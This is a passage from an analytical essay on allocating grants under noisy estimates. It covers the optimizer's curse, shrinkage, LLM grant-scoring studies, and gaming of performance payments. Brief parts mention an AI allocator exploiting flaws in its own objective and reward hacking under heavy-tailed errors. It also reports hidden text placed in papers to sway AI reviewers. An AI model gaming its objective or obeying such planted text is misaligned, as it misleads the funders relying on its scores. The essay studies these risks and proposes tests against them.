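That programme loses because the funder knows its value precisely, so error can't inflate its estimate. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a more extreme example. Five options are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five do $20 of harm each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased. By a rough calculation, an allocator that picks the highest estimate will choose a harmful option about nine times in ten. On average, the chosen option will have an estimated value of about $99 and a true value of about −$17.

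Ranking charities by raw estimates gives untested ones an advantage because they are harder to measure, and the advantage grows with the number of untested charities on the list. Untested charities are not necessarily worse than established ones.

The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what such errors do when an AI system trains against an imperfect measure of reward. One of their results applies to any allocator that accepts options scoring above a bar $t$. Let $V$ be an option's true value and $X$ its error. If $X$ is heavy-tailed, $V$ has a much thinner tail, and the two are independent, then (under mild technical conditions)

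$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

As the bar rises, the options that clear it become no better on average than options picked at random. But if the errors are thin-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options grows without limit.

If errors follow a bell curve, enormous errors are so rare that a very high score probably comes from a good option with a fairly lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error, which could have happened to any option. The next table repeats the earlier calculation using errors with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

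| Options on the list | Average top score | Average true value of that option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

A funder who searches 10,000 options now picks a worse grant than one who searches ten, even though the grant has a much higher score.

Thin tails are not enough to prevent this if some estimates are noisier than others. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only middling options, those with true values between −1 and 1, are estimated with error, while the estimates of very good and very bad options are exact. A high enough bar then selects mostly middling options that were overestimated. The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1, and with either limit, raising the bar eventually stops improving the average.

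The same researchers tested two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. Charity estimates are more worrying, because analysts multiply many figures together and an error in one can change the result a hundredfold.

GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* documents such a case from 2011. A major reference work on health priorities, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization helped produce, estimated that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life. That estimate ranked deworming second among all the health programmes in the book. After months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43.

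Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet's creator had counted every child at risk as a sufferer, when only about 5% were, and had applied the total for a million children to a group of about 209,000. The severity weight was also wrong, because someone had swapped two entries in a published table. A mild loss of ability counted as 0.463, not far from blindness at 0.6, instead of 0.024. A comparison with official statistics would have exposed the problem. By the spreadsheet's figures, Latin American schoolchildren lost 11.2 million years of healthy life to this one symptom annually, while the official total for the whole disease in that group was 31,000.

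The same book contained another error of this size, a misplaced decimal point that turned $336–$692 into $3.36–$6.92 for a different worm treatment. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two or three, a bell curve would almost rule out errors this large. GiveWell's best guess for deworming was $30 to $80, so deworming could still be a good use of money, but the errors had put it near the top of the list. An equally large error in the other direction would have put a good programme near the bottom, where nobody was likely to spend months checking it.

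Checking is itself error-prone. GiveWell made substantial mistakes in its first attempt at a correction, and in 2013 it published an account by an outside reader who had found a couple more errors in the spreadsheets behind its estimates.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. The funder starts with a *prior*, a view of how good such grants usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the best estimate of the true value is

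$$\hat{v} = m + B\,(u - m), \qquad B = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Here $u$ is the raw estimate, $m$ is the average value of such grants, $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of their true values, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors. $B$ is the share of the gap between the estimate and the average that the funder should keep.

In the first worked example, $m = 0$ and $B = 1/2$, so the top scores of 2.2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.4 shrink to 1.1, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.7. These match the true values, so the disappointment disappears. The ranking stays the same because every estimate shrinks by the same proportion.

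When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage also changes the ranking. In Arbital's example, the ten options have an average value of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. $B$ is about 0.98 for the well-measured options and 0.02 for the poorly measured ones. A harmful option would need a raw estimate of roughly $770 to win, which almost never happens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a fixed $B$ is wrong, because the funder should discount more extreme scores more heavily.

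Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, argued for this kind of scepticism in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors multiplying rough guesses together and giving to whichever charity scored highest. He pointed out that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would give the first restaurant 4.70 and the second 3.97.

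His argument is strongest against extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone offers an estimate of $X$ so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of $X$. The formula then gives

$$\hat{v} = \frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. A donor who cuts the claim of 100 by 90% as a precaution still values it at 10, which is about a thousand times too high. This depends on the error growing as fast as the claim, which is plausible for guesswork but not for a trial that finds a surprisingly large effect.

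Karnofsky did not want funders to run the formula on real charities. Nobody knows how much good the average charity does, or which charities belong in the average. He preferred to use his intuition, say so openly, and favour charities with strong evidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord, from the group Giving What We Can, raised good objections to the post. He agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but saw no reason to give up on maximising expected value, since a correct calculation would include the adjustment. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, replied that the post was about the difficulty of doing this in practice, because people who write numbers down are tempted to forget the caveats. Ord also doubted that the bell-shaped prior was right, because some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost. If the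 best programmes are further above average than the prior allows, the formula will discount them too heavily.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior's spread matters. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it represented a charity in the top 5%. If 95% of charities fall within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, the typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they span a ten-thousandfold range, the typical figure is about $4,500. Two careful people using the same method could therefore start from priors whose typical costs per life saved differ by a factor of 17.

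Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities by intuition is still choosing among uncertain options, so the optimizer's curse applies to their favourite too. Others can at least challenge a written prior, such as GiveWell's published moral weights.

For an AI allocator, the greater danger is an error in the prior or in $\sigma_e$. Arbital warns that a search over very many options tends to find such errors. If an analyst records a speculative estimate as reliable, that estimate will barely shrink, and a wide enough search will rank it first. The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025) raises the more basic question of where the probability distributions come from. A funder can partly answer this by recording its predictions and comparing them with later results.

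### Grants close to the bar

GiveWell has started to do this. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (July 2025) compares predictions with later estimates for two grants in Nigeria, one to New Incentives for its vaccination payments and the other to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements.

| Grant | Deaths averted, predicted | Deaths averted, later estimate | Benchmark multiple, predicted | Benchmark multiple, later estimate |
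|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, $17 million | 4,300 | 7,900 | 11 | 25 |
| Helen Keller Intl, first $5.5 million spent | 2,200 | 450 | 24 | 2 to 11, depending on the state |

When GiveWell made the grants, vitamin A supplements looked about twice as cost-effective as New Incentives' vaccination payments. Later estimates reversed the order. New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40, partly through economies of scale and partly because the Nigerian currency fell. The vitamin A estimate dropped because new data showed less deficiency, and more children who would have received supplements anyway, than GiveWell had assumed.

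The higher estimate fell and the lower one rose, as we would expect from the optimizer's curse, but two grants are too few to establish a pattern. The later figures are still estimates, since nobody counted the deaths averted. GiveWell corrected the New Incentives lookback within two weeks because a mistake had roughly halved the programme's apparent impact.

Noisy estimates make a hard funding bar risky. In a June 2026 webinar, GiveWell researcher Alex Cohen said that New Incentives had been near the bar when GiveWell first considered it, and that rejecting it would have been a mistake. He said it is tempting to reject a grant estimated at 8 times the benchmark because the bar is 10, as if the 8 were precise. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of a factor of two. Before any shrinkage, a grant estimated at 8 then has about a 37% chance of truly being above 10, and a grant estimated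 at 12 has about a 40% chance of being below it. A hard bar would still fully fund the second grant and give the first nothing. Some research funders instead use a lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality.

A funder can only look back on grants it made, so lookbacks will reveal programmes it overrated but few that it wrongly turned down. If it learns only from lookbacks, it may become too cautious. To counter this, Cohen proposes collecting evidence from outside the spreadsheet, by talking to recipients and officials and by checking whether death rates fall where a programme operates.

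### How noisy AI scores are

Language models can score many more proposals than people can, so the size and distribution of their errors matter more. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested six models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Each model scored each application five times, and the researchers compared the averages with experts' scores. The mean rank correlation was 0.22. The best result, 0.33, came from Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was given only titles and summaries.

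Two expert panels that scored the same application agreed much better, at 0.62, but there were only 26 such cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. The models did about as well without the main text of an application as with it, which led Sandström and Thelwall to call the scores pattern-based guesses. The models' scores also agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts' scores, so the models probably share some errors, which averaging their scores cannot remove.

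The experts were also an imperfect standard. A 1997 analysis of the same competition found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same score, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

In the larger British test by Thelwall and colleagues, the best model picked the proposal that reviewers preferred from a pair 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Running it ten times per proposal instead of five raised its correlation with the average reviewer only from 0.24 to 0.26. Repeating runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct the model's consistent mistakes.

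A funder can also use the British data to estimate how much to shrink a score. If two reviewers make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals $B$. Reviewers correlated with one another at 0.24, so a funder should keep only about a quarter of the gap between one reviewer's score and the average. By the same reasoning, one reviewer's score has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$ with the quality that reviewers are trying to judge, though "quality" here includes any prejudice they share. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, which implies a correlation of about $0.19/0.49 \approx 0.39$ with that quality.

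On these figures, a reviewer who read 100 proposals and chose the best would get one about 1.2 standard deviations above average. The model would have to score about 1,000 to do as well. That is easy for a model, so it could compete with the reviewer despite its noisier scores, provided its errors are thin-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, scoring the extra 900 could make the choice worse. A funder would need to know how often a model gives a very high score to a very bad proposal, and none of these studies reports that.

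*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare every pair of proposals in past application rounds for experiments at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The correlation between the model's rankings and the human rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically about 0.6. The researchers broke ties in each ranking by consulting the other, which raised these correlations somewhat.

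Ding and colleagues also compared the model's and the human reviewers' rankings with the number of papers that accepted proposals later produced, using a measure on which a random order would score about 0.5. On one instrument the model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47, and on another the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51. They correctly conclude that the model did no worse than people at spotting productive proposals, but neither did much better than chance. Reviewers had already rejected the proposals they thought weakest, which makes the rest harder to tell apart. A count of papers is also only a proxy for useful science.

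In the trial at Stanford Impact Labs, the AI ranking matched generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals that the funder eventually backed. The test favoured the reviewers because they had drawn up the shortlists. A good proposal that they missed had little chance of funding, so it would count against an AI system that ranked it highly. Staff also found that using the AI ranking might change the shortlist more in some fields and methods than in others, and they could not yet tell whether this was bias or better judgement. If it is bias, it would affect every proposal in a field at once. Shrinking all the scores by the same proportion would not correct that bias or account for anything the score leaves out.

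The models named in these studies date from 2025, and the best current systems may be much more accurate. A funder can check by having a current model and two independent reviewers score the same few hundred past proposals. How closely the reviewers agree would show how noisy their scores are as a standard for judging the model. The funder could start by reading the proposals where the model's score differs most from both reviewers' scores.

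## What recipients do when money follows the number

Recipients can distort a ranking too. Once they learn that their funding depends on a number, they have a reason to raise that number, even in ways that help nobody.

### A model of paying for a measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem through a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right, because pay affects both how hard people work and how they divide their effort.

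George Baker later developed a simpler model, which *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) explains using two activities. A charity carries out amounts $a = (a_1, a_2)$ of these activities. The vector $f$ gives the good done by one unit of each activity, and $g$ gives the points one unit of each adds to the charity's score. The charity produces value $f \cdot a$ and a score of $g \cdot a$, apart from random noise. Its effort costs $|a|^2/2$, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the one before. The funder can observe only the score, and pays a fixed sum plus $b$ per point.

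A charity that cares only about its own finances will choose $a = b\,g$. The net gain, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is then

$$b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2, \qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}.$$

If the funder could pay for value directly, the charity would choose $a = f$ and the net gain would be $|f|^2/2$. Dividing the best achievable gain by this ideal gives

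$$\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{|f|^2\,|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. The more closely the measure matches the funder's values in direction, the more of the ideal gain the funder can obtain.

Suppose a tutoring charity can teach children to read or drill them on old test papers. Drilling raises their scores twice as fast as teaching them to read, but they learn nothing from it, so $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 2)$.

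| Payment per point | Teaching | Drilling | Test score | Value to children | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (the best rate) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Ideal: pay for teaching itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the best rate achieves only a fifth of the ideal gain, and any rate above 0.4 is worse than paying nothing for results. But the test score keeps rising with the rate, so a funder who watched only the score would be tempted to keep increasing the payment. Changing the test would work better. If new questions every year reduced the effect of drilling to 0.5 points per unit, the best rate would be 0.8 and the funder would get 80% of the ideal gain.

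Choosing the measure that has tracked the goal most closely in the past doesn't solve the problem. Gibbons gives the example of a company's earnings and share price, which may move together because both follow the business cycle. Paying managers for earnings can still lead them to neglect the company's future. Similarly, if tutors have no reason to drill children for tests before the payments begin, test scores will be an excellent guide to reading in the old data. An AI system that selected measures by their accuracy on that data would miss the risk that paying for scores leads tutors to drill.

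The squared-cosine rule also assumes that doing more of one activity doesn't make the other easier or harder. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, drops that assumption. In his example, only the first activity has value but the measure counts both equally, so the rule predicts that the funder can obtain half the ideal gain. The funder can actually obtain three-quarters if each activity makes the other easier, and less than half if they compete for the same hours.

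Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in some cases the best payment for results is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. Suppose the job is worthless without care, attention to speed leaves less for care, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's attention away from care, so the flat fee is better. These assumptions are stark, but the last one fits many charities. In Baker's model, a charity without performance pay does nothing, but most real charities would keep teaching. The tutoring example therefore probably understates the case for an ordinary grant.

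They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A health funder could pay one organisation for each vaccination and give another a fixed grant to train nurses.

### Payments for vaccinated children

Vaccination looks like a good candidate for payment by results, since a dose is easy to define and research has established its benefits. In 2000 Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy and deliver vaccines, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi based the payments on the governments' own reports.

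*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared those reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations.

| | Official reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated in 51 paid countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Payments made, and payments the surveys would justify | $290 million | $150 million |
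| Worldwide coverage, 1999 to 2006 | 81% to 90% | 69% to 74% |

Gavi therefore paid about $39 for each additional child that surveys confirmed. Six countries reported about four times the increase found in surveys, ten reported more than double, 23 overstated it by a smaller margin, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, officially reported coverage was almost 100%, while surveys put it close to 50%.

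Surveys can be wrong too. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) notes that some mothers forget doses, so the truth probably lies between the survey and official figures. Official figures can also be too high without dishonesty, for example if a campaign vaccinates the same child twice. But steady errors of this kind would affect figures from both before and after the payments began, whereas Lim and colleagues found that the gap widened in countries that received the payments, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

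Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, reached a similar conclusion about Africa. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the Center for Global Development's summary of their work, puts the resulting overestimate of coverage at 5% across 41 countries. An overestimate that small can explain payments almost twice as high as they should have been, because Gavi paid for increases in coverage. If coverage rises from 70% to 75% and a government reports 80%, it has overstated coverage by about 7% and doubled its reward.

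Sandefur and Glassman found a similar problem in primary schools. When African governments abolished school fees and began to pay schools per pupil, the gap between official enrolment and survey estimates, which had been 2.4 percentage points, grew by roughly 10. Schools were misleading their own governments, whereas in the vaccine case governments had misled a foreign donor, so an honest minister could have passed on false enrolment figures. A funder has to know where false numbers enter the reporting chain before it can decide whom to check.

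Gavi checked the reports with audits that, according to the health blog Malaria Matters, followed the paperwork through four districts in each country. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization*, a study of nine countries that went through two such audits between 2002 and 2005, found that reporting improved and that coverage rose in eight of them. The study doesn't show what would have happened without the payments, and an audit of paperwork can miss a dose that a nurse recorded but never gave.

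The payments may still have helped. Surveys confirmed 7.4 million additional vaccinated children, and *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimates from survey data that coverage with this vaccine rose by 8 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. That estimate covers everything Gavi did, including supplying vaccines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the $20 reward. *GAVI halts reward payments* (Development Today, 2008) reports that Gavi froze the payments after Lim and colleagues published their findings. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes the scheme as defunct and calls for better checks on the data. Removing a reward does not by itself make records accurate, since officials may still want to look successful.

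### Exam prizes in Kenya

In western Kenya, a Dutch charity rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results, which were much harder to falsify than a clinic's register. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial of the programme in 100 primary schools. In 1998 and 1999, teachers at 50 of them could win prizes, such as a suit worth $51 or a tea set worth $34, if their pupils did well in the district exams. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and nearly half the schools won one.

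The designers had anticipated several kinds of gaming. They judged each school by its average across grades 4 to 8, so that teachers had no reason to undermine one another. They gave absent pupils marks lower than they would likely have scored by guessing, to stop schools from keeping weak pupils away. They counted only pupils enrolled when the programme began, so that schools could not gain by recruiting better ones.

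Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exams. The designers had hoped the penalty for absence would also discourage children from dropping out, but the dropout rate did not change. Pupils who took the exams did improve on them. Gains on the charity's own tests, which had no link to the prizes, were small and could have been due to chance.

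The pattern suggests that pupils learned exam technique. They improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer. Teachers were absent about 20% of the time before the programme, and their attendance did not improve. But schools with prizes became more likely to offer exam preparation sessions, by 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. The gains on the prize formula disappeared once the programme ended.

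The average effects on the unrelated tests were close to zero or slightly positive, so these results don't show that the prizes harmed anyone's education. Exam results also matter to a Kenyan child who wants a place at secondary school. But places are limited, so a child who gets one by learning to guess well takes it from another child.

Three-quarters of teachers told the researchers that they had set more homework, but pupils in schools with and without prizes reported the same amount of homework. The programme would have looked like a clear success if the charity had judged it by its exam formula and a survey of teachers. The separate tests revealed the problem because teachers had nothing to gain from preparing pupils for them.

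### Job training in the United States

A threshold gives people a reason to change the timing of the results they report. Gibbons describes how division managers at the food company Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose from the previous year, so they shifted shipments and paid for services in advance to keep profits rising steadily.

In the 1980s and 1990s, training centres in a large federal programme for poor and unemployed Americans could earn awards for meeting targets, such as the share of people who had a job when they left the programme. Staff had some choice about when to record that someone had left, so they could time those records to help meet the targets.

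Suppose the target is a 60% success rate, and 55 of the 100 people who have finished training at a centre have jobs. If the centre closes all 100 files, its rate is 55% and it misses the award. If it leaves the files of 15 unemployed people open until next year, its rate becomes 55 out of 85, or 65%, and it qualifies without finding anyone else a job. A centre that is certain to miss the target instead has an incentive to close as many unemployed people's files as possible, so that they don't lower next year's rate.

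Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that this practice took resources away from useful work and harmed the programme's true goal. *A General Test of Gaming*, also by Courty and Marschke, proposes a way to detect gaming that researchers cannot see directly. It compares how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after an organisation starts to reward the measure. If the correlation falls, as it did in data from a public organisation, gaming is a likely cause. The test requires a good estimate of the true goal in both periods, which many funders have never collected.

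Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which government officials set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and officials revised it when they discovered the gaming. Managers sometimes learned to game the revised measure too.

Centres could also improve their results by *creaming*, choosing the applicants most likely to find work anyway. If a centre trains ten people like applicant C in the job-centre example, whose chance of work rises only from 85% to 90%, it can expect to report nine successes, but the training will have produced only half a job. According to Barnow's *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, the government tried to limit creaming by paying bonuses only to centres where at least 65% of participants were "hard to serve". A centre could still choose the people within that group who were easiest to place.

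Not every centre took the opportunity. In a 1996 study of the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, Heckman, Smith and Taber found that caseworkers tended to accept the least employable applicants, although the awards favoured accepting the most employable. Their wish to help the people in greatest need seems to have outweighed the incentive.

Recent theory suggests how a funder could use such motives. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers a company whose investors want both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. It shows that the investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then reward profit strongly without the manager neglecting impact. By the same logic, a funder that pays for job placements should look for grantees who would rather help the hardest cases. These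 grantees are hard to identify, since every applicant has a reason to claim that motive.

### Two programmes that limited gaming

Payment by results has also worked without much visible gaming. *Should Aid Reward Performance?* (Olken, Onishi and Wong, 2014) reports a test in about 3,000 Indonesian villages. The government gave villages grants to improve twelve indicators of health and schooling, such as prenatal visits, vaccinations and school attendance. In a randomly chosen group of subdistricts, a fifth of the following year's money depended on how each village performed relative to its neighbours. Other subdistricts received the same grants without that condition, and a third group received none.

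The incentives improved preventive health care at first, especially in the least developed areas. An earlier version of the paper credited them with half to three-quarters of the programme's effect on the health indicators. The incentives made no difference to schooling, and their effect on health faded over time. The researchers found no systematic manipulation of the scores and no shift of money towards richer areas.

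Several features probably helped. The bonus went into a village's budget for services, so nobody could simply pocket it. Only a fifth of the money depended on performance, which kept the payment rate low, as is optimal in Baker's model when the measure is imperfect. Neighbouring villages competed for a fixed sum, so inflated figures in one would have cost the others money and given them a reason to object. The researchers could also compare results using household surveys that did not affect the payments. The trial tested the incentives as a package, so it can't show which feature mattered most.

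Educate Girls, an Indian charity, took part in a development impact bond in rural Rajasthan from 2015 to 2018. The UBS Optimus Foundation put up about $270,000, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to repay it according to results. Children's progress on a test of basic reading and arithmetic determined 80% of the payment, and the enrolment of out-of-school girls determined the rest. IDinsight, which had no stake in the outcome, tested the children.

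Payments under this contract were based on a comparison group, whereas the Utah preschool bond relied on an assumption about what would have happened without the programme. IDinsight randomly assigned villages to receive the programme or not, and the contract paid for the difference in learning between the two groups. The programme ran in 166 schools in about 140 villages. The charity couldn't earn more by working where children were already improving, because similar villages in the comparison group would have improved too. It also couldn't choose which villages to include after the lottery.

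After two years, Educate Girls had reached only about half of its three-year learning target. It then changed its lessons, gave absent children extra help, and finished at 160% of the target. The investor got its money back plus a return of 15% a year. Enrolment reached 116% of its target, but this part of the contract had no comparison group, so the figure may include girls who would have enrolled anyway.

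The learning result is much more credible than the Utah success rate. What happened in Kenya could still have happened here, because the charity knew which skills IDinsight would test and had a strong reason to concentrate on them in the final year. But teaching to a test does less harm when the test asks children to do what the funder wants them to learn, such as reading a simple story. The design was also expensive. A village-level trial of a $270,000 programme makes sense if other funders will use the findings, but few funders could afford one for every grant.

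### Writing for an automated reviewer

An AI allocator may exploit flaws in its own objective, but applicants can mislead even one that doesn't. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, a term from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. Once applicants learn the scoring rule, they change what the allocator observes about them if the likely benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The allocator therefore has to choose a rule that will work on applications changed in response to it.

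Suppose a funder supports every proposal that scores at least 70, and a consultant can add 10 points to any proposal without changing the project. If every applicant hires a consultant, the funder can raise the threshold to 80 and select the same projects as before, but the applicants have paid for nothing. If only the richer half can afford one, no single threshold will select those same projects. A threshold of 70 admits richer applicants whose projects deserve 60 to 70, and a threshold of 80 excludes poorer applicants whose projects deserve 70 to 80.

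Applicants can also respond in ways the funder wants, such as by running a pilot. In one example from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), a student can raise a grade by studying or by cheating, and the teacher chooses how much weight to give homework and exams. The teacher should give more weight to work where studying raises the score more than cheating does. This is Baker's model, except that the designer chooses the scoring rule and therefore $g$. Data on past students may show which scores predicted success, but the teacher also needs to know what students could do to raise each score and whether doing it would teach them anything.

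People already respond to the formulas that select households for aid. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials in Colombia learned the formula for the country's poverty score, an unusual number of households began to score just below the limit for receiving benefits. Phone records may be as easy to influence. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that paid Kenyan volunteers according to formulas based on their phone use. When volunteers knew the formulas, those that allowed for how easily people could change each habit outperformed those from standard machine learning. Togo's phone model had no such protection, although people had little chance to learn its rules in an emergency.

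Written applications are even easier to change, and people change them partly according to who they think will read them. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that an AI system would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human assessor. An allocator would learn less about how such applicants really differed, even if none of them lied.

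Some authors go further. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding text intended to sway AI reviewers in 17 research papers, from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. Those papers are a tiny share of the papers posted online each year, and the count doesn't measure how often the attempts worked. But they show that some researchers expected an AI system to review their work and were willing to influence it, even though many conferences then forbade reviewers to use one.

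Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote. In simulations covering 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Simple countermeasures reduced the bias by more than half. A funder that scores proposals with a popular model could give the same advantage to applicants who happen to use it.

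Good writing used to be some evidence of the writer's ability because it took effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on a website for freelance work. Before language models, employers favoured letters tailored to the job, and the workers who wrote them tended to be better. Once anyone could generate such a letter, it was much weaker evidence of ability. In the paper's model of the market, losing this signal makes employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A foundation that relies on well-written letters of interest could similarly end up funding fewer strong applicants and more weak ones.

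Research funders are already receiving applications written with AI. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after finding that some were using AI to submit large numbers, in one case more than forty in a single round. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals from two large universities together with published awards. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were more similar to work that the same agency had recently funded. They were also more likely to succeed at the NIH, but not at the National Science Foundation. Researchers who use AI may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI writing wins grants. Some of the help is also desirable, because scientists should not lose funding for writing poorly in English,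 and AI editing may bring a proposal's score closer to the quality of the project.

Baker's model shows why making proposals easier to write could matter so much. In the tutoring example, the best payment rate secured 20% of the ideal gain. If software cut the effort needed for the useless activity to a tenth, the charity would do far more of it, and the best rate would secure only about 2%. Real proposals can be polished only so far, which limits the waste. But once every application reaches that limit, polish no longer helps a funder tell them apart.

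*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses several defences against gaming, including keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random or after the work is finished, and combining many measures. Secrecy makes it harder for honest applicants to understand or challenge a decision. It is also a weak defence if the scorer is a public language model, because applicants can guess which one and ask it to criticise their drafts. Choosing the measure afterwards works better for grants that a funder renews. If a charity knows that an evaluator will later test some of its promised outcomes, but not which ones, it has a reason to work on all of them.

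Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. A funder can do this cheaply with an AI reviewer. It could have a language model rewrite fifty past proposals without changing the projects, then have the reviewer score both versions. If rewriting alone moves proposals across the funding line, the reviewer is partly scoring the prose, and the funder should give more weight to things an applicant cannot change by rewriting, such as results someone else has measured.

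## Checking reports with independent measurement

*Independent measurement* is data collection by people who neither run a programme nor gain from its results. Most funders rely on their grantees' own reports instead, because independent measurement costs more and takes longer. The governments that over-reported vaccinations to Gavi had a financial reason to exaggerate, but a charity's figures can be even less accurate when nobody intends to exaggerate.

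### The chlorine dispensers

A chlorine dispenser is a tank that stands beside a village well or spring. People turn a valve to release a dose of chlorine into a jerrycan, then fill the can with water. The chlorine kills germs as it mixes with the water.

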